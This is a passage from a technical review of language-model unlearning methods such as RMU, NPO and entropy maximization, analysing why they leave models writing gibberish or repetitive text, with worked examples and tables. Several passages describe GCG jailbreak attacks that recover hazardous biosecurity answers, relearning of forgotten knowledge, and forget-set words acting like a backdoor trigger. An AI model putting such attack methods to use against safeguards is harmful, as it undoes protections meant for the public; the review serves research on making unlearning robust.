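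The loss involves only one layer, so the method takes little compute. Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP benchmark, found that updating that layer and the two before it was enough. They used encyclopedia text as the retain set because retain text similar to the forget set let the model relearn what it had lost.

### Why random activations become random tokens

The layers above $\ell$ learned to process activations from real text. A random vector resembles none of these, so there is no reason to expect their output to suit the prompt. The earlier example with two-number states shows a simple version of this effect, with $\ell$ as the last layer. The state (4, 1) gave "fiction" 83% and "running" 1.5%. If $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 5, RMU moves the state to (3, 4), and the probabilities become 30% for "fiction", 25% for "novels", 6% for "romance" and 39% for "running". The entropy rises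 from 0.86 to 1.8 bits. Any other forget prompt would get the same four probabilities, because the target doesn't depend on the prompt.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, turned this idea into a formal account of lowered token confidence. They assume that unlearning moves the activation of every forget token to $c\,u + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error with variance $\eta$. If $g$ stands for the later layers and $W$ for the matrix of output vectors, the logits are approximately

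$$W g(c\,u) + W\,\nabla g(c\,u)^\top \epsilon.$$

The logits follow a normal distribution around $W g(c\,u)$, and their spread depends on $\eta$ and on how strongly the later layers react to small changes. Dang and colleagues interpret this randomness as low confidence, which leads the model to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also suggest that a larger $c$ makes the logits more random.

The formula supports only part of this. It shows that the logits vary around a centre that doesn't depend on the question, but not that the predictions at that centre are flat. If $W g(c\,u)$ gives one token a logit far above the rest, the model will be confident and wrong. In the two-number example, raising $c$ from 5 to 20 moves the state to (12, 16) and lifts "running" to 65%. The argument about $c$ also relies on the variance of $c\,u$, but RMU draws $u$ only once, so that variance describes differences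 between training runs, not between tokens of one model.

If every position had exactly the same activation, the later layers would produce the same next-token probabilities at every step. Greedy decoding would then repeat one token, while sampling would draw unconnected tokens from a fixed distribution. The same RMU model could therefore produce a repetition loop or high-entropy gibberish, depending on the decoding method.

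Gu and colleagues' measurements on WMDP biosecurity questions are more consistent with flat predictions after RMU than with peaked ones. The ten highest logits for the first answer token were relatively small in the original model and after RMU, but not after gradient ascent. This is evidence against extreme overconfidence after RMU, but it doesn't show that RMU makes a model less confident.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, connect random steering to gradient ascent. If someone adds small random noise $v$ with mean zero and variance $\mu$ to an activation $z$, the expected loss on the forgotten answer is about

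$$\ell(z) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 \ell(z)\big).$$

The trace measures how sharply the loss curves around $z$. Assuming the loss curves upward, the noise raises it on average, as gradient ascent does. RMU fits the assumptions behind this analysis poorly because its target may lie far from the original activation and has only positive entries.

### Adaptive RMU and deeper layers

RMU works less well in the middle and later layers. Dang and colleagues found that the forget loss fails to converge when the activation is longer than the coefficient $c$, which sets the length of the target. For example, if the activation has length 40 and the target has length 7.5, training has to turn the vector and also shrink it to less than a fifth of its size.

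They also added a fixed amount of noise at one layer at a time in three ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and measured the relative change in the output of the layers above. Noise at later layers caused less change, so those layers need more noise for the same disruption.

Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed coefficient with one that follows the size of the original activation:

$$\text{target} = \beta\,\|h_0(x_f)\|\,u$$

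With $\beta = 2$, an activation of length 40 gets a target of length 80, and one of length 5 gets a target of length 10. The method therefore works at most layers without a separate search for $c$ at each one, and it needs no extra computation.

Chen and colleagues applied RMU and Adaptive RMU to Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on WMDP biosecurity questions fell from 64.7% to 28.8% with RMU and to 25.3%, about the level of guessing, with Adaptive RMU. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 56.9% with RMU and to 55.0% with Adaptive RMU. Neither test measures whether Adaptive RMU makes the model write worse text than RMU does.

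### What an RMU model writes

Free-form answers vary, even between models unlearned with RMU. Gu and colleagues asked a model about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. After RMU, the model made up a description of the drug, while after NPO it repeated abnormal tokens. Fan and colleagues' RMU model answered a WMDP question with nonsense.

The invented description shows that some information about the question still reached the later layers, so the activations can't all have been identical. It also means that a fluency check would pass some misleading RMU answers. Gu and colleagues counted refusals or statements of uncertainty on only 1.36% of the biosecurity questions after RMU, compared with 1.85% before.

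Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) report the most useful fluency scores in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*. They made four models forget 20 TOFU authors and had a judge model rate the answers from 0 to 10. The forget score measures how completely the material disappeared.

| Model | Fluency before unlearning | Fluency after RMU | Forget score after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.7 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
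| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 9.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 |

The two models that forgot most lost about two points of fluency, while the one that forgot least stayed fluent. Forgetting alone can't explain the loss, because the retrained models had forget scores of about 7.6 and fluency scores of about 9.7.

Fluency on forget prompts probably dropped more than the table suggests, because the published figure combines the judge's ratings for forget and retain prompts. If the two sets count equally and the 8B model's retain answers stayed at 9.9, its forget answers scored only about 6. If forget prompts make up less than half of the average, their score was even lower.

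### Does a meaningful target help?

Some researchers blame the random target for incoherent output. The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* had already used a meaningful vector instead. Its method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), took a keyword such as "bioterrorism" and compared the model's activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". Training then moved the activations on forget text in the novice direction.

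CUT hardly affected ordinary conversation. On MT-Bench, which rates replies in multi-turn dialogues, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 7.33 to 7.20 and the larger Yi-34B's from 7.65 to 7.11. The gradient-ascent method of Yao and colleagues lowered Zephyr's score to 1.00. Under attack, however, the unlearned Yi-34B wrote gibberish rather than what a novice might write. Li and colleagues attacked it with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The original model gave the answers within 50 search steps, while the unlearned one was still producing gibberish after 2,500. The test used only two hazardous prompts, and the attack strings are often nonsense themselves, so they may have contributed to the gibberish.

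Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, compared random and meaningful targets. To get a concept vector, they collected pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as whether an answer is true. They trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell the two groups apart, then used its weights, scaled to length 1, as the vector $\lambda$. Training pushed each forget activation toward $h_0 + c\,\lambda$. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B, with the last two columns from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

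| Target | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Word overlap with reference answers | Accuracy, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 54.4 | 58.4 | 45.5 | 39.0 |
| Random vector | 25.6 | 55.9 | 47.7 | 38.4 |
| Truthfulness vector | 28.2 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 44.9 |

Both targets removed the hazardous knowledge about equally well, and the truthfulness vector also improved answers to unrelated questions. In another experiment, the target was a vector pointing from negative to positive sentiment. After unlearning, the model labeled only 44% of negative film reviews as negative, compared with 77% with a random vector and 83% before unlearning. The target's meaning therefore affects the model's behavior outside the forget set, despite the retain term.

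None of this shows that the text on forget prompts became more coherent. TruthfulQA does not cover biosecurity, and word overlap on it was no worse with a random vector than before unlearning. A fair test would sample answers to the same hazardous questions from both models and have people rate them without knowing which model wrote each one.

ReVa, the method proposed by Gu and colleagues, offers better evidence for using a meaningful target. They took 20 prompts that an RMU model had refused to answer, extracted the direction in its activations associated with refusing, and continued training with that direction in place of the random one. Refusals on the biosecurity questions rose from 1.36% to 60.86%. When the questions were asked twice, the share refused both times rose from 0.19% to 45%. A refusal is readable text, so at least three-fifths of the first answers were not degenerate. The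 rest could be anything from correct answers to gibberish.

A refusal may suit this kind of training particularly well. RMU and ReVa replace the activation with a constant vector, which removes most of what distinguishes one question from another. The model needs that information to answer a question about a virus, but not to say "I don't know." CUT and the concept-vector method instead add a vector to the original activation, which can keep more information about the question if $c$ is small compared with the activation. The choice between replacing and adding could therefore affect coherence as much as the vector's meaning does. *Beyond forgetting* holds this choice constant by adding the vector whether it is random or represents truthfulness.

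### Maximizing entropy over the whole answer

Entropy maximization acts on the model's output instead of its activations. Yuan and colleagues wanted unlearned models to avoid plausible falsehoods, which could mislead readers or force the person concerned to reveal the truth. GPT-4o classified 74% of the answers that TOFU's retrained model gave to forget questions as hallucinations. So instead of the retrained model, they chose as their ideal a model with random weights, which has no knowledge and predicts every token at random.

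Their loss is the KL divergence between the predicted distribution $P_t$ at each position and the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ over a vocabulary of $K$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ME} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,\mathcal{U})\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,\mathcal{U}) = \log K - H(P_t).$$

Since $\log K$ is a constant, lowering the loss raises the entropy $H$. The loss can't fall below 0, which it reaches when all tokens are equally probable, so it can't diverge as it can in gradient ascent. The sum covers the $T$ tokens of the question as well as those of the answer. This loss is used together with an ordinary training loss on the retain set.

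In the Carmen Montenegro example, the first step of size 1 lowers the logit of "fiction" by 0.34 and raises those of "novels" by 0.18, "romance" by 0.11 and "running" by 0.05, so the sensible alternatives gain most at first. If training continues to convergence, each of the four tokens ends up with a probability of 25%, including "running", which began at 1.5%. With a full vocabulary, sampling from the converged model would produce random pieces of words. High-entropy gibberish on forget prompts is the stated goal of this method, whereas gradient ascent produces it by accident.

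Entropy maximization does less damage to the model's other knowledge than gradient ascent or NPO. Yuan and colleagues made Llama-3-8B forget 20 real people and tested it on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. Its score was 0.51 before unlearning and 0.49 after entropy maximization, but 0.07 after gradient ascent and 0.00 after NPO, each with the same retain loss. Model utility on other real people fell from 0.61 to 0.49 after entropy maximization, 0.24 after gradient ascent and 0.21 after NPO.

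Forget efficacy, the forgetting score in these experiments, was also the highest among the methods, at 0.93. But it measures how little the answers resemble the correct ones, so an answer of random tokens would score extremely well. Token entropy, which might at least detect loops, counts only toward the utility score on retained questions. Gu and colleagues also found that an entropy-maximized model rarely says it doesn't know, refusing only 3.6% of the biosecurity questions.

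### A constrained version with flattened logits

Entesari and colleagues changed two parts of this method. They set a limit on the retain loss instead of adding it with a fixed weight. If the original model's retain loss is 0.50 and the user allows an increase of 10%, the limit is 0.55. After an initial phase with a fixed weight, training raises the weight of the retain loss whenever that loss exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, potentially to zero. The forget loss therefore has more influence when the retain loss is below the limit.

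They also replaced the entropy loss with one that works on the logits:

$$\Big(\max_k z_k - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V} z_k\Big)^2,$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size. The loss is zero only when all logits are equal. For the four-token example, the highest logit is 4 and the mean is 1.75, so the loss is about 5.1. Its gradient lowers "fiction" and raises the other three by equal amounts, with no preference for "novels" over "running". When "fiction" and "novels" draw level at a logit of 2.5, they have 40% each, "romance" has 15% and "running" 5%, which a reader would hardly notice. Continued training then flattens these too.

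Entesari and colleagues chose this loss because the entropy gradient almost disappears as predictions approach uniformity. Suppose the top logit in a vocabulary of 32,000 is 1 above the others, which are all equal. The gradient pushing it down is less than 0.0001 with the entropy loss and about 2 with the new loss. The new loss should therefore get much closer to a uniform distribution. They also prove that a small gap between the highest logit and the mean limits the highest probability. For a gap of 5, the limit is about 0.5%, so sampling could hardly produce a loop of confidently predicted tokens. Greedy decoding could still repeat a token that leads by a tiny margin.

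On the four TOFU models, the method had forget scores of 8.6 to 10, but fluency fell from at least 9.7 before unlearning to between 7.3 and 8.0, the lowest or second-lowest of the six methods in each comparison. Entesari and colleagues call the loss on TOFU slight and suspect that the flattened logits caused it. They report that fluency on the other tasks was unaffected, and describe the lower score as a by-product of successful forgetting, since the model no longer makes coherent predictions on the forget set.

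"Slight" understates the damage if it lies entirely in the forget answers, because the combined score then hides most of it. Forgetting does not have to cause incoherence, since the retrained models are fluent. The flattened logits are a more convincing cause, because the loss pushes the prediction for every token of the answer toward uniformity, including the words that only hold the sentence together. Some later methods flatten the predictions only for the tokens that carry the fact. Fluency also fell on MUSE's news articles, from 9.1 to 7.8 for Llama-2-7B and from 9.2 to 8.4 for Llama-2-13B.

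## Broken text on prompts unrelated to the forget set

Unlearning can also worsen answers to questions unrelated to the forgotten material. In global degradation, training changes parameters used for all prompts, and the model writes worse on a wide range of questions. In word-triggered degradation, the model works normally unless the prompt contains a word from the forget set. Ordinary test questions reveal global degradation but can miss word-triggered degradation completely.

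### Global degradation

*ReLearn* reports GPT-4o's fluency ratings, from 1 to 5, for Llama-2's answers to questions that the model should still be able to answer. The table shows these ratings next to the share of facts the model kept out of those it was meant to keep.

| Method | Fluency, KnowUnDo | Facts kept, KnowUnDo | Fluency, TOFU | Facts kept, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.99 | 98% | 4.99 | 94% |
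| GA, with training on the retain set | 1.39 | 7% | 2.05 | 23% |
| GA, with a KL penalty | 3.19 | 10% | 1.01 | 2% |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 3.76 | 40% | 3.80 | 47% |
| NPO, with a KL penalty | 4.75 | 29% | 3.60 | 45% |
| The paper's own method | 4.99 | 74% | 4.99 | 89% |

On KnowUnDo, gradient ascent with retain training left a model that could hardly write a sentence about the facts it was supposed to keep. NPO with retain training did much better, with an average GPT-4o score of 3.76. That average doesn't show whether all the answers were slightly clumsy or some were broken and the rest perfect. If GPT-4o gave only 1s and 5s, about 31% of the answers were broken.

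A model can lose knowledge and stay fluent. NPO with a KL penalty scored 4.75 for fluency on KnowUnDo while keeping only 29% of the facts, so many of its answers must have been fluent and wrong. With gradient ascent, the KL penalty protected fluency better than retain training on KnowUnDo but worse on TOFU. A variant that updates only the parameters most relevant to forgetting lowered the fluency of NPO with a KL penalty from 4.75 to 1.25 on KnowUnDo, although it might be expected to limit the damage.

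These retained questions are close to the forget set. In KnowUnDo, they concern the same invented authors whose addresses the model should forget, so they contain the same names. In TOFU, they concern other authors but use similar wording. On less related tasks, the accuracy of the paper's gradient-ascent model fell only slightly, from 45.2% to 44.2% on MMLU and from 19.0% to 18.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Models normally write out their solutions to GSM8K problems, so a model that could no longer write at all should have scored close to zero. The damage was probably concentrated on questions about authors.

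Some models become repetitive on unrelated prompts after unlearning. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They then gave it 500 general instructions and measured the entropy of the two- and three-token sequences in its answers, where a lower value means more repetition. In one run with the constrained method of Entesari and colleagues, the entropy fell from 752 to 362. A judge model compared the answers with the original model's and gave them a score of 21.5%, where 50% would mean equal quality. The damage did not show in MMLU accuracy, which was 58.0% before unlearning and 57.9% after.

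Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) argue in *CURaTE* that changing a model's weights inevitably damages other knowledge, and that each further forget request makes the damage worse. One answer reported by Peleg and colleagues may be an example. They used gradient difference to make a model unlearn four topics in sequence, starting with the Challenger shuttle, and then asked it which college friend went to India with Steve Jobs in 1974. The model should have retained this fact, but it repeated the word "space". The word may be left over from the shuttle topic, although a single answer can't establish that.

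### Words that trigger the damage

In their work on random perturbations, Dang and colleagues tested what happens when a harmless question contains one term from the forget set. They removed biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then gave it MMLU questions in which they had replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biosecurity texts. One anatomy question about a compressed facial nerve, for example, listed the virus as a possible symptom.

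This change should make a question slightly easier, because the virus is an obviously wrong answer. The original model did improve, from 58.4% to 59.8%, but all the unlearned models got worse. The last column of the table shows results for the paper's proposed remedy, which adds noise during training.

| Method | Ordinary MMLU | With the virus name | With the virus name, after noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
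| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| RMU variant that adds a random vector to the activation | 56.6% | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| NPO with a squared-error penalty | 56.2% | 43.2% | 46.3% |

The accuracy of the model unlearned using NPO with a KL penalty fell almost to 25%, the level of random guessing, although its score on ordinary MMLU was only 2.6 points below the original model's. The test measures accuracy, so it shows that the word leads the model to wrong answers but not whether the model would write nonsense.

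Peleg and colleagues examined the text written by models that had seen the word "Challenger" only in questions about the disaster. They asked the models ten harmless questions containing the word, such as which American company makes the Challenger muscle car. The RMU model answered all ten with gibberish, and its answer to the car question repeated "in the year" several times in a row. When they wrote "challenger" with a lowercase c, the same model answered "Dodge", and its other answers were also plausible, though often wrong. The capital letter changes the tokens that the model receives, so the RMU model seems to have learned to react to particular tokens rather than to the subject of the disaster.

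The other methods failed differently on these questions:

- Gradient difference often produced repetitive or incoherent answers with either spelling, which suggests broader damage.
- NPO rarely produced gibberish, but in two answers it brought up the disaster without being asked.
- JensUn, a method that trains the model to reply "No idea", put "No" into six answers with the capital letter and two without it, sometimes as "NoNoNo".
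- The method of Entesari and colleagues wrote fluently in all ten cases.

Dang and colleagues compare this behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training. RMU trains the model to connect the words of the forget set with a random activation, so a harmless prompt containing one of these words can set off the same reaction. Even a partial reaction can cause damage. In the earlier example with two-number states, RMU raised the probability of "running" from 1.5% to 39%. If a trigger word moves the state only halfway to RMU's target, the probability is still about 10%. If that probability stayed the same at every step, a sampled 20-token answer would have an 87% chance of containing the unsuitable word.

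Their formal analysis treats the effect of the trigger as random noise with mean zero and variance $\eta$ in the activation. The change in the model's output is then approximately

$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \eta J^\top J),$$

where $J$ measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the activation. As support, they plotted the changes at layer 7 along their two main directions and found roughly bell-shaped clouds centred near zero. But the standard procedure for finding these directions first subtracts the average, which puts the centre at zero in any case. If they followed it, the plot couldn't reveal a steady push toward RMU's random vector, which is what the backdoor explanation predicts.

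The strength of the trigger depends on the word and on the training settings. Dang and colleagues measured how close in meaning two-word phrases from the forget documents were to their source documents. The closest phrases lowered accuracy the most, so a topic's typical vocabulary is riskier than incidental words. A longer target vector in RMU also made the models more vulnerable.

Their remedy adds small random noise to the frozen original model's activations on retain text, which serve as the training target for that text. This makes the unlearned model less sensitive to small disturbances. The noise restored nearly all the accuracy lost with Adaptive RMU. For NPO with a squared-error penalty, it restored only about a quarter of the accuracy lost on the altered questions, measured against that model's ordinary MMLU score. However, models trained with noise recovered the forgotten knowledge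 faster when retrained on a few forget examples.

### Why nearby facts suffer most

The closer a retained fact is to the forget set, the more it tends to suffer. A simplified model with one changing output vector shows why. Suppose training lowers the logit of one token by 1 on a forget prompt, and the state for that prompt is $h_f$, a vector of length 1. The smallest change that does this subtracts $h_f$ from the token's output vector. On another prompt with state $h_r$, also of length 1, the same change lowers the token's logit by the overlap

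$$s = h_f \cdot h_r.$$

The other prompt loses only 0.1 if the overlap is 0.1, but 0.9 if the overlap is 0.9, which is almost as much as the forget prompt loses.

A retain example can prevent this, but at a price. The shortest change to the output vector that lowers the logit by 1 on the forget prompt and leaves the retained prompt exactly as it was has length

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s^2}}.$$

The relative size of the required change is about 1.005 for an overlap of 0.1, 2.3 for 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. Forgetting a fact while keeping a close neighbour therefore requires a larger change, which can disturb prompts that neither the forget set nor the retain set covers. A distant retain example gives little protection to the neighbour, because the update that repairs the distant prompt barely affects the nearby one.

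Peleg and colleagues sorted retained questions by their distance from the forget topic, and their results fit this pattern, with larger losses on the nearest questions. For the Challenger disaster, the nearest questions concerned the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. The most distant questions covered topics absent from the retain set. After the models had unlearned four topics in sequence, accuracy on the nearest questions fell from 44.0% to 17.3% with gradient difference and to 24.0% with NPO. On the most distant questions, it fell from 57.2% to 47.0% with gradient difference and to 45.4% with NPO.

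### Which retain data limits the spread

Peleg and colleagues built a data set named SUITE to find out what a retain set should contain. It covers the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and the legal guardianship of Britney Spears. Besides the questions graded by distance, its retain set has three other kinds:

- questions with the form of a forget question but another subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres;
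- questions that use words from the forget topic in another sense, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench;
- general knowledge, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

For comparison, they also trained models on a narrower retain set that covered only related topics, such as other space missions, and included no facts about the shuttle Challenger. The table shows these models' accuracy on each kind of retained question.

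| Method, narrow retain set | General knowledge | Same question form | Same words, other sense | Facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 86% | 36% | 70% | 44% |
| Gradient difference | 64% | 6% | 42% | 0% |
| NPO | 85% | 26% | 58% | 16% |
| RMU | 84% | 34% | 56% | 0% |

Gradient difference lowered accuracy in every column. RMU hardly affected accuracy on general knowledge or questions of the same form, but lowered it on questions containing the topic's words. The third column covers 50 questions, so RMU's drop from 70% to 56% is seven answers, and the ten "Challenger" questions that produced gibberish could account for all seven. An evaluator who tested only general knowledge would have found the RMU and NPO models almost undamaged.

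Training on the full SUITE retain set instead of the narrow one raised average accuracy on retained questions from 23.8% to 45.2% for gradient difference, close to the original model's 51.1%. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 49.8% for RMU and fell from 40.8% to 39.8% for NPO. The data doesn't explain all of the gain for gradient difference, because the experimenters tuned each method separately for each retain set. On the full set, gradient difference used a learning rate ten times lower than on the narrow set and weighted the retain loss twice as heavily as the forget loss instead of equally.

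A cleaner test kept the learning rate and the number of training samples constant and removed one kind of question at a time. It used only JensUn++, the paper's own method, which trains the model to refuse. Average accuracy on retained questions was 50.5% with the full set, 50.0% without general knowledge questions, 49.5% without questions that reuse the topic's words, and 48.5% without questions that share the form of a forget question. The last kind seems to matter most, but the differences are small. Removing the questions that reuse the topic's words even raised accuracy on such questions from 62% to 68%. Peleg and colleagues suggest that the questions about the shuttle already supplied the word "Challenger" in a harmless context.

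The evidence favours retain questions that resemble the forget prompts in wording and subject over a large collection of general text, though it is weaker on fluency than on accuracy. In the cleaner test, JensUn++ wrote no gibberish on forget questions with any of the retain sets, so that test can't show which data would prevent broken text in a method prone to it. In a further experiment, Peleg and colleagues paired each forget question with a retained question of the same format during training. This improved forgetting for four of the five methods, while JensUn++ revealed no forgotten facts with or without it. The pairing had no consistent effect on retained accuracy.

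Another option is to leave the model's weights alone. Bae and colleagues store each forget request as a vector representing its meaning and compare every incoming prompt with the stored vectors. If the similarity passes a threshold, the system returns a stock refusal. Otherwise, the original model answers. They train the comparison on pairs of questions that share most of their words but differ in meaning, the kind of prompt that misled the RMU model. The system can still mistake a harmless question for a forbidden one, but the user then gets a refusal instead of broken text.

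## Learning rate, training length and choice of checkpoint

The same unlearning method can leave a model fluent or broken, depending on the training settings. The learning rate, the number of training steps, the weight of the forget term and the size of the forget set affect how far training moves the model from its starting point. The experimenter also chooses which checkpoint (a model saved during training) to report, and several common selection rules can lead to choosing a broken one.

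### Learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each update. In the earlier four-token example, gradient ascent with a step size of 1 reached a reasonable model at the fifth step, when "novels" had 56% and "fiction" 32%. With a step size of 5, the same example goes as follows:

| Step | fiction | novels | romance | running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 11% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 57% | 32% | 8.2% | 2.6% |
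| 2 | 3.8% | 88% | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

"Fiction" falls from 57% to 3.8% in one update, so no checkpoint resembles the good one from the slower run. Stopping early doesn't help if the updates are so large that they skip the right stopping point.

Methods also tolerate different learning rates. In the artificial classification task in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the experimenters looked for rates that kept training stable for 2,000 steps. When the forget and retain examples came from clearly separate groups, they chose 0.0005 for gradient ascent and 0.005 for NPO. When both sets followed the same distribution, they chose 0.0001 for gradient ascent and 0.05 for NPO, which is 500 times higher. They expected the learning rate to affect mainly the number of steps a method needs, and to have less effect on the trade-off between forgetting and retention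 during training. That is plausible for small updates, but the table shows how large updates can skip some of the intermediate stages.

There is little evidence on how the learning rate affects a language model's writing. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains one method at several learning rates and scores each resulting model's fluency. The closest is *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), which tried RMU on Llama-3-8B with learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.0001 and steering coefficients from 5 to 1,000. The experimenters kept the setting that most reduced accuracy on the target questions with little loss of accuracy on MMLU.

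MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so selecting models by MMLU score could favour one that no longer writes well. When Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3 8B Instruct, NPO and RMU had similar results on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO did much worse on tests of instruction following and school maths that require written answers.

### Number of steps

The best-known curves come from the TOFU experiments in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 32 questions, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The step counts in the table are calculated from the batch size.

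| Authors to forget | Steps in ten epochs | Forget quality, gradient ascent | Forget quality, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 to 20 | Peaks at the sixth step, then collapses | Nearly perfect, then level |
| 10 | about 60 | Peaks below 0.05, then collapses | Levels off above 0.05 |
| 20 | about 125 | Peaks below 0.05, then collapses | Levels off above 0.05, but only with a retain loss |

In the two-author task, the peak still came at the sixth step when a retain loss was added to gradient ascent. AdamW changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, regardless of the gradient's size, so each parameter had moved by at most about 0.00006 by the peak.

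The curves for 10 and 20 authors may miss a short peak, because the experimenters tested those models only once per epoch, about every 6 or 12 steps. With two authors, they tested the model after every step.

They also report that the right stopping time for gradient ascent varies from case to case with no visible pattern, so a developer can't reuse the stopping time from one forget set on the next. The type of data is one reason. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning In- vs. Out-of-Distribution Data in LLMs Under Gradient-Based Methods*, found that examples unlike the model's usual training data took more steps to unlearn but offered a better trade-off overall. When the examples resembled the usual data, the model's performance decayed rapidly during unlearning.

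NPO's plateau is in forget quality, and a model can keep losing other abilities while that score stays level. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) tested an NPO model after every epoch while it unlearned ten TOFU authors. Its model utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11 in ten epochs. In the SimNPO experiments on the same task, NPO lowered utility from 0.62 to 0.57. The starting models differed, and other settings probably did too, so the damage from ten epochs of NPO can vary widely between experiments.

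### Weight of the forget term

The overall size of the gradient hardly affects AdamW's updates, so only the ratio between the weights of the forget and retain terms matters. Raising the retain weight therefore has the same effect as lowering the forget weight.

The best retain weight depends on the task. A weight of 5 was too high for forgetting 20 TOFU authors with NPO, but the same experimenters chose 5 for 100 authors and 12 for 180.

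Some methods are much less sensitive. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) removes harmful replies while keeping a model's medical or mathematical ability. The paper varied the weight between forgetting and retention from 0.2 to 0.8, and up to 0.95 for the OLMo-2 models, which trained more stably when forgetting counted for more. For many models, neither retention nor forgetting changed much. But the paper measured forgetting by how often harmful prompts succeeded, and a model that answered them with gibberish would also score well.

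In smoothed gradient ascent, a negative smoothing rate trains the model normally on the harmless substitute texts, while a positive one applies gradient ascent to them as well. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* gives results for several rates on the Harry Potter task. The forget gap measures how far the model's forgetting is from the retrained model's, and 0 is ideal. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia passages.

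| Smoothing rate | Forget gap, Llama-2-7B | Perplexity, Llama-2-7B | Forget gap, OPT-2.7B | Perplexity, OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.13 | 6 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 0 (plain gradient ascent) | 0.46 | 47 | 2.73 | 10⁷¹ |
| −0.2 | 0.08 | 29 | 0 | 6 × 10⁷² |
| −0.4 | 0.54 | 11 | 0 | 7 × 10³⁰ |

For Llama-2, changing the rate from −0.2 to −0.4 brought the perplexity close to the original 9.0 but made the forget gap seven times as large. OPT-2.7B had a perfect forget gap at both negative rates but predicted ordinary text far worse than random guessing would.

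### A strength sweep that scored the writing

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) contains one of the few published sweeps that show how a setting affects the answers to forget prompts. Its method, CLReg, adds a contrastive term to the usual forget and retain losses. This term pulls the model's internal vector for a forget question towards the vector for a paraphrase of the same question and pushes it away from the vectors for retained questions. The term's weight, $\lambda$, is 1 by default.

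A Llama-3.2-3B model was trained with CLReg and SimNPO to forget 20 TOFU authors, then generated answers to all 400 forget questions. P(clean) comes from the gibberish classifier, and the 4-gram share measures repetition.

| Strength λ | 0 (SimNPO alone) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(clean) | 0.868 | 0.887 | 0.781 | 0.585 | 0.481 |
| Share of the most frequent 4-gram | 5.6% | 7.6% | 22.8% | 47.4% | 61.8% |
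| Share of distinct tokens | 93% | 86% | 61% | 38% | 28% |
| Combined unlearning score | 0.688 | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.780 |
| Recovery of forgotten answers | 0.310 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

At a strength of 0.3, the classifier rated the answers slightly more coherent than those of SimNPO alone. However, the other two measures of the text show a little more repetition, and the results come from a single training run, so it is safer to call the answers about as coherent as SimNPO's. At the default strength, the answers are clearly worse. If every answer were either a pure loop or as varied as SimNPO's, a 4-gram share of 47.4% would mean that about 44% of them were loops. The same calculation with P(clean), counting a loop as 0, gives only 33%. The classifier may score loops above 0, or many answers may be only partly broken.

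The combined score is the harmonic mean of model utility and a forget score. For each measure of forgetting, the forget score measures how far the model has moved from the original model towards the retrained one, and anything beyond the retrained model counts as 1. An answer that repeats one word has almost no overlap with the correct answer, so it scores 1 on such a measure. Tang and Khanna acknowledge that the combined score can't detect unusable output. Between strengths of 0.3 and 1, it rises by 0.019 while P(clean) falls by 0.30.

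They argue that the gains at the default strength are still real, because CLReg also made the forgotten answers harder to recover. To test this, they trained each unlearned model on 40 of the forget questions and tracked how quickly the probability of the forgotten answers rose again. CLReg slowed the recovery, with the largest effect at a strength of 0.3. The higher strengths that produced incoherent text therefore gave no extra protection on this test.

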